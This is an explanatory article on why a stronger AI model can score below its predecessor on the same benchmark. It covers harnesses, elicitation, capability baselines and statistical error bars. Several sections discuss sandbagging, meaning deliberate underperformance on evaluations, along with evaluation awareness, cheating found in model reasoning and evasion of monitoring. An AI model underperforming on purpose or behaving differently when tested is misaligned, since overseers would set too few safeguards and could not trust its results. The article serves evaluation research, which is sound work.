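# When a stronger AI model scores below its weaker predecessors on the same task

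## What it means for a stronger model to score lower, and why evaluators notice

Testers compare each new large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with older ones by giving them the same tasks. A newer or larger model generally scores higher, but not on every task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 6 points higher on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and 62 to Sol's 55 on its coding index. But on DeepSWE, one of the coding tests, Astra scored 68% and Sol scored 72%.

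A score drop is a result in which the model that testers judge stronger scores below a weaker one on the same task. The weaker model is often an earlier model in the same developer's line, but it can also be a smaller model of the same generation. Most of the known causes are unintentional, but safety evaluators pay attention because a model that could do well on a test and deliberately did badly would produce the same result.

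### From a question to a score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, and a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. DeepSWE is a benchmark, and running Astra on it is an evaluation.

A benchmark question passes through several pieces of software before the model's answer is scored. The harness, the program that runs the test, adds instructions to the question, such as to reply with a single letter. The chat template formats this text as a conversation, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A model learns to read one such format in training and may do worse with another. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the words, parts of words and digits that the model processes.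 If the task calls for tools, such as a terminal for running code, the harness operates them and passes the output back to the model. Finally, the harness looks for the answer in the model's text, a step testers call answer extraction, and scores it.

So the same question can be put in different forms to two models, or to one model on different days. Terminal-Bench v4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, counts towards both of Artificial Analysis's indices. Astra scored 59% on it in the Intelligence Index and 56% in the coding index, where it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding program. Sol scored 40% and 37%. Each model's three-point drop could come from the harness or from chance, but it is nearly as large as the gap on DeepSWE.

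A model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The developer then shapes it into an assistant through post-training, which includes safety training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. On most tests, a refusal scores no points, even where the model could have answered.

Testers therefore have to work to get a model's best performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as the techniques for recovering a model's true level of capability, whatever is holding it down. In practice these are better prompts, tools, settings that let the model reason for longer, and sometimes extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. It cites a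 2024 result from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, in which elicitation affected performance on certain multi-step tasks far more than the model version did. If that result holds at all widely, readers can conclude little from a four-point gap between two versions until they know that the testers put equal effort into eliciting both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success, which are details an outsider needs to explain a score drop.

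### Ability, effort and measurement

A score mixes three things: what the model can do, what it tries to do, and what the test records.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the tendencies of AI systems, treats a capability as a latent property, one that isn't observed directly but explains and predicts success across many tasks. The paper also assumes that capability is monotonic, meaning that more of it never hurts. That assumption makes a score drop puzzling. If only programming skill affected DeepSWE scores, and Astra had more of it than Sol, then Astra could do worse only by bad luck. So either Astra has less of the particular skill that DeepSWE calls for, or something other than skill affected its score.

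One such thing is effort, which covers whether the model answers or refuses, how long it works before it stops, and whether it aims for the right answer. Using the word implies nothing about what, if anything, a model experiences. Researchers prefer the term "propensities", which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines as what a system tends to do, as opposed to capabilities, which are what it can do. More of a propensity is not always better. Too little caution may lead a model to make careless mistakes, but too much may keep it from ever finishing the task.

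Artificial Analysis found a possible case of a stronger model scoring lower on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Astra's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, was about 45 points below Sol's. Astra also took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, and a model that stops sooner may well produce less finished work. But on the coding index, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol and still scored 7 points higher, so brevity alone is not enough to explain the lower rating.

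A score can also depend on how the test was run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release on September 3, originally gave wrong figures for Astra on HealthBench, a set of evaluations on health questions. OpenAI corrected them on September 22, after finding that it had misconfigured the runs. Even when the test harness works as intended, the score depends on the testers' decisions. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating. A tester who counts such runs as successes will publish a different score from one who counts them as failures.

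An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose a new model can answer 80 of the 100 questions on a test, and its predecessor can answer 74. The new model refuses 5 of the questions it could have answered, and the harness fails to recognise another 3 of its correct answers because their layout is unexpected. If the old model loses nothing in either way, it scores 74 and the new one scores 72. An evaluator who sees only the two totals cannot tell whether the new model lost points in these ways or really can answer no more than 72 questions. Tests meant to measure propensities have a similar problem. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, they often confuse a tendency with a capability, or with a refusal, when their questions vary in difficulty.

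### Sandbagging, by a model or by its developer

Van der Weij and colleagues brought the word "sandbagging" into AI research in a 2024 paper, which defined it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. "Strategic" means that the underperformance has a purpose. A model is sandbagging if it picks wrong answers to questions about hazardous chemistry in order to appear harmless, but not if it merely gives the right answer in the wrong format. Open refusal is different from sandbagging because the evaluator can see it and allow for it.

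Other definitions are looser. Taylor and colleagues describe a model concealing its true capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues describe performance below a model's capabilities, "potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions". Because it includes the word "potentially", the second definition, read literally, would cover many innocent failures. The narrow definition is more useful for explaining score drops, because the difficulty there is distinguishing strategic underperformance from other kinds.

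A low score may reflect the developer's strategy rather than the model's. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* separates developer sandbagging, in which the company arranges for its model to score low, from AI system sandbagging, in which the strategy originates in the model. The word "sandbagging" on its own usually refers to the second kind. The post compares the first kind to Volkswagen fitting diesel cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests. A developer might do something similar to escape a costly safety requirement, and the resulting scores could look exactly like those of a model that underperformed without any such arrangement. The two kinds need different remedies, because outsiders need independent access to the model to guard against developer sandbagging, while in AI system sandbagging the developer itself may need protection from a false result.

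Researchers disagree about how much strategy the published examples involve. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, notes that in the paper that coined the term, the researchers had instructed the model to give wrong answers.

### Why a score that is too low matters

Developers use some evaluations to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. These frameworks typically commit a developer to certain safeguards if its models reach certain capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model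 at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. In the *Preparedness Framework* itself, the purpose of elicitation is to detect when a model has reached these levels.

The Astra system card shows how a threshold works in practice. ProtocolQA Open-Ended is one of four tests that OpenAI uses for the High level in biology. In each of its 108 questions, the test-taker gets a published laboratory protocol with a serious error in it, along with the failed result, and must explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists, all with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and set its indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 54%. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI still treats Astra as High in biology because it judges the model to be above the threshold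 on the other three tests.

On a test of this size, each question is worth a little under one percentage point. A model able to answer 60 of the 108 would pass, at 55.6%. If the harness misread three of those answers, the same model would score 52.8% and fail. A small drop can therefore change the result when a model is near the threshold. Far below the threshold, even a large drop may not matter. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, which OpenAI is now retiring, Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%, both well below the 30% threshold. The drop is still odd, and refusals do not seem to explain it, because a helpful-only version of Astra, which OpenAI had trained to answer without refusing, also scored 0.0%.

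A score that is too high leads a developer to apply safeguards that the model did not need, but Taylor and colleagues warn that a score that is too low could put a model with dangerous capabilities into use with too few safeguards, without its users or outside parties understanding the risk. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a study of small language models instructed to do badly, argues that such scores would also cause any governance regime that relies on evaluations to systematically underestimate what models can do. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound because more prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

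At the Critical level, the consequences begin before release. After OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored all of its tool use inside the company, and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. If its tests had understated Astra's hacking skill, OpenAI would have had less reason to take these steps.

Evaluators can't observe a model's true ability directly, so they look for signs that a score understates it, and a better score from a predecessor is one of the easiest to find. METR also looked for other signs when it evaluated GPT-5, released in August 2025. It used an automated review of the model's reasoning to help determine that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether METR's measurements could be misleading. The problem has since become harder.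 When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed substantial awareness of the situation in the model's reasoning, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR added that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the model remarked so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo did not regard its tests as reliable evidence of the model's alignment, that is, of whether it would behave as people intend.

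Evaluators can't rely on score drops to catch every model that holds back, because one that held back only a little could still score higher than its predecessor.

### The candidate explanations

Before asking why a stronger model scored lower, an evaluator has to establish that it should have scored higher on this particular task, and by how much. If it should have, there are six main possible explanations. It makes sense to consider deliberate underperformance last, because the other five are more ordinary and mostly easier to check.

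1. The drop may be chance, since luck can put the better model behind on a limited number of questions, and even a model that improves overall gets some questions wrong that its predecessor got right.
2. The model may give correct answers in a form that the scoring rules do not accept.
3. The prompt, chat template, tokenizer or test settings may have changed, or may suit the older model better.
4. Safety training may lead the newer model to refuse questions that it could answer.
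5. The model may really be worse at the task, either because later training damaged a skill or because the task shows inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow.
6. The model may be able to do the task and be sandbagging.

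## Working out the score a stronger model should get

An evaluator can spot a score drop by comparing the stronger model's score with the weaker one's. To judge whether the drop is surprising, the evaluator also needs a baseline, which is the score the stronger model should have got. The observed score minus the baseline is the residual. The simplest baseline is another model's score on the same test. More elaborate baselines use the results of many models across many tests, and they sometimes lead to a different conclusion.

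### Choosing the models to compare with

The weaker model in a comparison can be a predecessor or a smaller, cheaper model from the same family. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, came in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Artificial Analysis gave them scores of 47, 42 and 38 on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, each at its highest effort setting.

Earlier generations are an imperfect guide because a developer changes so much from one to the next, including the training data, the post-training, the tools a model learns to use and how long it reasons. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) has a table that shows how much the data alone can matter. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training its Llama-2-7B further, largely on computer code. CodeLlama-7B had about a quarter more training data in total, so it would rank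 as the stronger of the two by amount of training. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 34% to Llama-2-7B's 13%, and it also beat the 30% of Llama-2-70B, a model ten times its size. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 31%, below Llama-2-7B's 44%.

Reasoning effort is just as hard to hold constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) lists Claude Opus 4 with a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the generation before, with 64,000. Using settings with the same name doesn't solve this, since Astra used far fewer tokens than Sol on coding tasks when both were set to "max".

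Smaller siblings usually share more with the model in question, so size is more likely to be the main difference. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, complicates the comparison. It can give a small model skills that its size alone would not have, so the larger model may score lower after only a minor slip. Ho and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose distillation, and that flagship models may be partly distilled too. They raise the possibility that OpenAI distilled its o3 model partly from GPT-4.5.

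Clean comparisons across sizes are therefore rare. For one analysis, Ho and colleagues needed families of models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, the calculation that goes into training. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The expected gain from a bigger model varied even among these. The fitted slopes imply that ten times the compute adds about 0.28 units of capability in one family and 0.46 in another, on a scale where the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about one unit. On some tests, scores fall as models get larger. In the scores that Ruan and colleagues collected for Pythia, a family of open research models, the result on the TruthfulQA test falls from 48% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest.

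Comparing a new model with both the previous generation and its own smaller siblings helps narrow down the cause of a low score. If the new model and its siblings all trail the previous generation, the cause is probably something the new generation shares, such as its post-training or chat template. If the new model also trails its siblings, new training data becomes a less likely explanation, since the siblings probably had much the same data.

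### Deciding which model is stronger

"Stronger" has to mean stronger on other tests, because neither a model's release date nor its size reliably shows how strong it is. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, two months after the full version of o1, yet Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 2.09 and o1's at 2.28. They also rate GPT-4o-mini, a small model, slightly above the original GPT-4.

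A model's score on one other test is a weak basis for predicting the score it should get. Ho and colleagues checked how well various measures predict METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Their combined capability estimate had an R² of 0.85, meaning it accounted for 85% of the variation. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher R² than the combined estimate, at 0.97, but that figure was based on only about ten models.

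If a model's strength is estimated from an average that includes the disputed test, a bad result on that test lowers the estimate and so looks less surprising than it should. The effect can be large, as in Artificial Analysis's coding index, which includes DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA. Astra trailed Sol by four points on DeepSWE but led by 19 on Terminal-Bench and by eight on SWE-Atlas-QnA, where Artificial Analysis gave it 62% to Sol's 54%. Across the three tests, Astra's average lead is 7.7 points, close to the published seven. Without DeepSWE, the lead is 13.5 points, nearly twice the published gap, which makes Astra's DeepSWE result more surprising.

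The remedy is to leave the disputed test out of the data used to predict its score. Ruan and colleagues did this when they predicted scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also left GSM8K out when predicting scores on three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, because it may already cover those skills. But an evaluator who removes every coding test before predicting a coding score loses the best evidence of how well the model codes, and can only estimate what a generally strong model would get.

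Leaving out one test also doesn't help detect a model that underperforms on every test, for example by imitating a weaker model, because its estimated strength would fall along with its scores.

### Predicting a score from one number

Ho and colleagues, who work at the research institute Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, turn these comparisons into a formula. They assume that each model has a single underlying capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, on the same scale:

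expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability, C, equals the test's difficulty, D, has an expected score of 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as C rises above D and falling towards zero as C falls below it. The slope, a, sets how sharply the score changes. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything within a narrow range of capability. A test that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentler slope.

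Nobody can observe C, D or a directly. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to search for the values that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, because the method depends on overlap. A model tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one links the two, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data, with the numbers rescaled.

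The formula was tested on data it was not fitted to, using ten-fold cross-validation. This method fits the formula to nine tenths of the data, predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has been predicted. The R² was 0.86 and the mean squared error was 0.0098. The square root of that error is about 0.1, so a typical prediction misses by roughly ten percentage points. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% gave almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the exact shape of the curve matters little.

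As an invented example, with larger units than those above, suppose that a test has a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 155, and that the old model has a capability of 150 and the new one 160. For the old model, a(C − D) is 0.15 × −5, or −0.75, so the formula gives 32%. For the new model, it is +0.75, which gives 68%.

Suppose that the old model scores exactly the expected 32% and the new one scores 45%. An evaluator who compares only these two scores will see a normal gain of 13 points, but the new model's score is 23 points below the baseline. The formula predicts 45% for a model with a capability of about 153.7, so on this test the new model shows little more than a third of the improvement that it shows elsewhere. This shortfall needs the same explanation as a score drop, even though the new model still scored higher than the old one.

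A model can also score below its predecessor while staying close to its expected score. Suppose a new model with a capability of 151 has an expected score of 35%. If it gets 31%, it has scored below its predecessor, but the residual is only four points and there may be nothing to explain.

### How large a residual has to be

A shortfall of 23 points is more than twice the method's typical error. If the errors followed a bell curve, a shortfall that large would turn up about once in a hundred predictions. An evaluator who checks a new model on 40 tests would then have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one, if the errors were independent. The next step is to rerun the test and look at the error bars before interpreting the gap.

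Any error in the estimate of the model's capability also makes the baseline wrong. In the example, if the new model's true capability is 157 instead of 160, the expected score falls from 68% to 57% and about half of the residual disappears. These errors shift predictions near 50% the most, because the curve is steepest there.

Other errors run in a consistent direction, so an evaluator can allow for them. The most important comes from assuming that one number describes a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Ho and colleagues found that their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for multimodal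 work. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension, after general capability, that he called "Claudiness" and that separated models with strong coding but poor vision and mathematics from the rest.

So a Claude model that scores 15 points below its baseline on GeoBench may be typical of Claude models. Comparing its residual with those of its predecessors on the same test is more informative. The shortfall reflects a change that needs explaining if earlier Claude models met their baselines, but not if they also fell 15 points short.

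The test itself can also make the expected score wrong. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test gets about 25%, but the basic formula allows scores down to zero. Wrong answer keys cap scores below 100%, so the formula expects too much of very strong models, and they show a shortfall that has nothing to do with them. Few models have done well on brand-new tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. An overestimate makes the baseline too low, so a new model could fall well short of its real ability without showing any residual.

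Developers can cause a similar effect by tuning their models for well-known benchmarks. Those benchmarks will overstate the models' general ability, and the models will then seem to fall short on an obscure test. Ho and colleagues looked for this by estimating capability twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results and once from benchmarks on which they had not. The first estimates were 0.12 units higher, while frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. Tuning for benchmarks probably can't explain a large residual across the industry, though an average over many models is weak evidence about any one of them.

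Finally, the formula uses scores without adjusting for how they were obtained. Many came from outside sources that did not use the same software for every model, and where a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. An evaluator who runs a new model once, with a plain prompt, can therefore expect some shortfall, because the baseline is built partly from other models' best results.

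### Predicting a score from several abilities

Ruan and colleagues had proposed a related method, called observational scaling laws, a year and a half earlier. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size or training compute. They work within a family of models trained in the same way but are unreliable across families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues suggested that families differ only in this efficiency, and that a few underlying abilities predict performance for all of them. Since anyone can estimate those abilities from published test scores, the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret.

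They began with the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements with a few numbers, showed that the scores largely rise and fall together. One component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second, which leans towards mathematics and code, and a third, which mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%. Each model therefore gets three numbers, whereas Ho and colleagues would give it one. To predict a model's score on a new test, the researchers weight the three numbers by how much each seems to matter for that test, add them up, and put the result through an S-shaped curve.

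The weights make the baseline more specific to the task. When Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test models on tasks that take many steps, programming ability carried a lot of weight. A model that is generally strong but mediocre at programming would therefore get a lower baseline on these tests than it would from a single-number formula. The single-number baseline would be too high, so the model would appear to fall short.

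They also ran a harder test than cross-validation. They fitted their curves to the 47 models with the least training compute and used them to predict the scores of the 30 with more. Predictions from the three abilities were much closer than predictions from compute alone, including on tasks where earlier researchers had thought success arrived suddenly and unpredictably. For the two agent benchmarks, they held out the best-performing tenth of the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and closely predicted their scores from models that scored more than ten points lower. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, and by September they had results for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the curves extrapolated accurately to these models too.

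Ruan and colleagues measured the error separately for each task, so they give no single figure to compare with the ten points of Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues hid a random tenth of their data, which left plenty of comparable models on either side of each missing score. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of models stronger than any in their data, as an evaluator with a new flagship must do. Their success is therefore encouraging, but their agent result rests on a handful of held-out models, and most of their work used base models, which have had no post-training. Post-training introduces the refusals and changes of answer style that cause many real score drops. Ruan and colleagues also say that they did not account for test questions leaked into training data, or for differences in efficiency between models of the same family.

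For most purposes, the single number is good enough to flag a result, and it covers far more models and tests. Before taking a flagged result seriously, it makes sense to check whether the model still scores below a baseline that accounts for what it is good at.

### When the yardstick moves

All of this assumes that the measure of overall strength stays the same, but the Intelligence Index changed in September 2026. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, Astra and Sol both scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index. So OODA Loop's news brief, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, described Astra as using fewer tokens than Sol "for similar performance". Within a week, the index had been revised twice and Astra was six points ahead of Sol, although neither model had changed.

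| Index version | Astra's lead over Sol | Main changes from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August 2026) | 0 points (61 to 61) | New grader models; updated banking test |
| 4.2 (September 4) | 4 points | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond; changed weights |
| 4.3 (September 2026) | 6 points (53 to 47) | Harder Terminal-Bench; AutomationBench-AA replaced the banking test |

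A coding result on which Astra trailed Sol by four points would have been unremarkable under the first of these versions, which rated the two models equal, but it is a score drop under the third. Comparing scores from different versions causes worse confusion. Setting Astra's 53 on version 4.3 beside Sol's 61 on version 4.1.1 would show an eight-point drop that never happened. Claude Opus 5 went from 63 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), to 51 on version 4.3, again without any change to the model.

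The index is a weighted average, so each test's contribution to Astra's six points can be estimated. The new edition of Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, and Artificial Analysis found Astra 19.2 points ahead of Sol on it, which adds about 1.9 points to the overall lead. The largest contribution, about two points, came from the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge. Astra's rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%, and the measure has a weight of 5%. Version 4.1 also counted this measure, at 4%, so other tests must have cancelled out Astra's advantage in that version.

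The hallucination measure reflects a propensity more than a capability, since a model can improve on it by admitting ignorance more often. That may well make the model more useful, but it gives no reason to expect a higher score in programming or protein design. An evaluator would do better to leave the measure out of a baseline for such tests.

Scores could change even on a test that stayed in the index. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 33.2% for Astra and 28.2% for Sol on September 4. Five days later, it reported 31% and 27%. Its version history shows that the test's handling of oversized images changed between those dates. That may explain the difference, although the company doesn't say so.

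Users online criticized the timing of the revision. They didn't dispute that Astra was better than Sol, and some thought the equal scores on the old index were plainly wrong. But a tester who revises a measure only when its results look wrong will gradually push it towards what people already believe. One suggestion was for the company to update the index on a fixed schedule, regardless of the latest results. Others noted that the change favored OpenAI and would have looked better if it had come before the launch.

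Artificial Analysis said it had been working on version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent launches, but the frontier was now moving too quickly to wait. Another reason it gave was that GPQA Diamond had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. The revision also raised the share of the index that depends on private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. When version 4.3 followed, Artificial Analysis wrote that each change in the two updates "stands on its own merits".

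The individual changes are easy to defend. One gave programs in a scientific coding test 300 seconds to run instead of 60, so that slow but correct code no longer counted as a failure. Version 4.2 also didn't put OpenAI first, since Claude Fable 5.1 led it. But these points don't answer the objection about timing, because the company chose to make the changes the day after a launch whose result many users found implausible. If testers adjust an index until the newest model comes out on top, someone investigating a score drop can't use that index as independent evidence that the newest model should have scored higher.

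Version 5.0 of the index, in October, removed GDPval-AA, the occupational benchmark on which Astra's rating had fallen below Sol's. Anyone investigating that result can now use the index without circularity, but a similar drop in a future model would no longer show up in it.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing the comparison models, the tests and their weights before seeing the new model's results, and by running an unchanged copy of the old set alongside any revised one. Ruan and colleagues did something similar when they published their curves before the release of the models they wanted to predict.

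## Chance, and single questions that a better model newly gets wrong

Chance can mislead an evaluator even when the baseline is sound. A test has a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. A model's answers also vary from run to run. These effects can produce larger score gaps between two equally good models than most readers would expect.

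### How far luck can move a score

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For questions marked right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 60 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 5 points. The difference between two such scores has a larger error, because both scores vary. It is √2 times as large, or about 7 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. If two equally able models each took a separate 60-question test, one could score 85% and the other 72% with nothing to explain.

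OpenAI set a threshold of 54% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a biology test with 108 questions. A model able to answer 58% of such questions would have about a one in five chance of scoring below the threshold on a single attempt.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report standard errors with their scores, because they usually highlighted the highest score without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on draft guidance until March 31, 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors.

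A separate NIST publication, *New Report* (February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is worse at chemistry, and not just at these 60 chemistry questions, needs the wider error bars of generalized accuracy.

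Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Testers can reduce prediction noise by averaging the results of several runs, but this does not reduce data noise because every run uses the same questions.

Prediction noise can remain even when testers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In *EUREKA*, a Microsoft study of twelve leading models, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models the same questions three times at that setting. On 150 questions from MMMU, a test that involves images, Gemini 1.5 Pro's results differed between runs on 26% of the questions. Its total score varied much less, with a standard error of 2.3 points over the three runs, because most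 of the changes cancelled out. Some models were far steadier, and Llama 3.1 70B got identical results in every run of an instruction-following test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since it changes the model's behavior and can make the score less precise.

The simple formula also assumes that questions are independent, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get many questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 points to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true margins are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

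### Comparing answers to the same questions

Two models usually take the same test, so an evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose that a test has 400 questions. The new model gets 30 wrong that its predecessor got right, and gets 18 right that its predecessor got wrong. The net loss is 12 questions, or 3 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of the 48 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The typical imbalance between heads and tails in 48 tosses is √48, or 6.9, so the size of the drop in standard errors is

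z = (30 − 18) / √48 = 1.7

By convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens 5% of the time when the models are equally good. This drop falls just short; with 31 questions lost and 17 gained, z would be 2.0. An evaluator who had only the two totals, say 80% and 77%, would get a z of about 1.0 and see even less reason to look further.

For scores that are not simply right or wrong, Miller gives a more general formula:

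SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. It is higher when the same questions are hard for both models, and a higher r makes the error of the difference smaller.

Paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, and outsiders often have only the totals. For those cases, Wang gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one score. Pairing would therefore shrink the 14-point margin on the 60-question test to about 10 points. On the coding test DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra scored 68% and its predecessor 72%. By the same rule, if each model attempted each task once, that four-point gap would be significant in a paired comparison with about 500 tasks or more. An unpaired comparison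 would need about 1,000.

Averaging over many runs helps even more. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% on it must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, or by 8 points if the comparison is paired. If testers also average away most of the prediction noise, 2 to 4 points are enough.

A test can also be too small to detect a real drop. Using illustrative inputs and assuming no prediction noise, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time. Wang's rule gives about 1,400 for models that score about 80% and answer each question once. If a test of 100 questions shows no significant drop, that is therefore weak evidence that the new model is as good as the old one.

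### Looking at many tests at once

Suppose an evaluator compares two equally able models on 20 independent tests and flags any test on which the new model is more than 1.96 standard errors behind. Each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Someone who searches a long table for the new model's worst result should therefore expect to find an apparent decline even if the model is no worse.

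Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same questions and compared all six pairs. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in either direction would be 26%. In the simulation it was 19%, because each model appears in three of the pairs.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six small open models that had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three afterwards. One of those three was marginal, because it fell just short of significance under another reasonable method.

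Correcting for 20 tests raises the threshold for counting a drop as real from about 2 standard errors to about 3. The higher threshold also misses more real drops, which is a bad tradeoff for an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities. It may be better to keep the lower threshold and retest after any drop that exceeds it. The retest should use new questions, because if an unlucky choice of questions caused the drop, the same questions will produce it again.

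### Questions that flip from right to wrong

In the example, the 30 questions that the old model answered correctly and the new model gets wrong are called negative flips. They are common in ordinary updates, including those that improve a model overall. A single one can still look alarming, because the new model apparently can't do something that its predecessor could.

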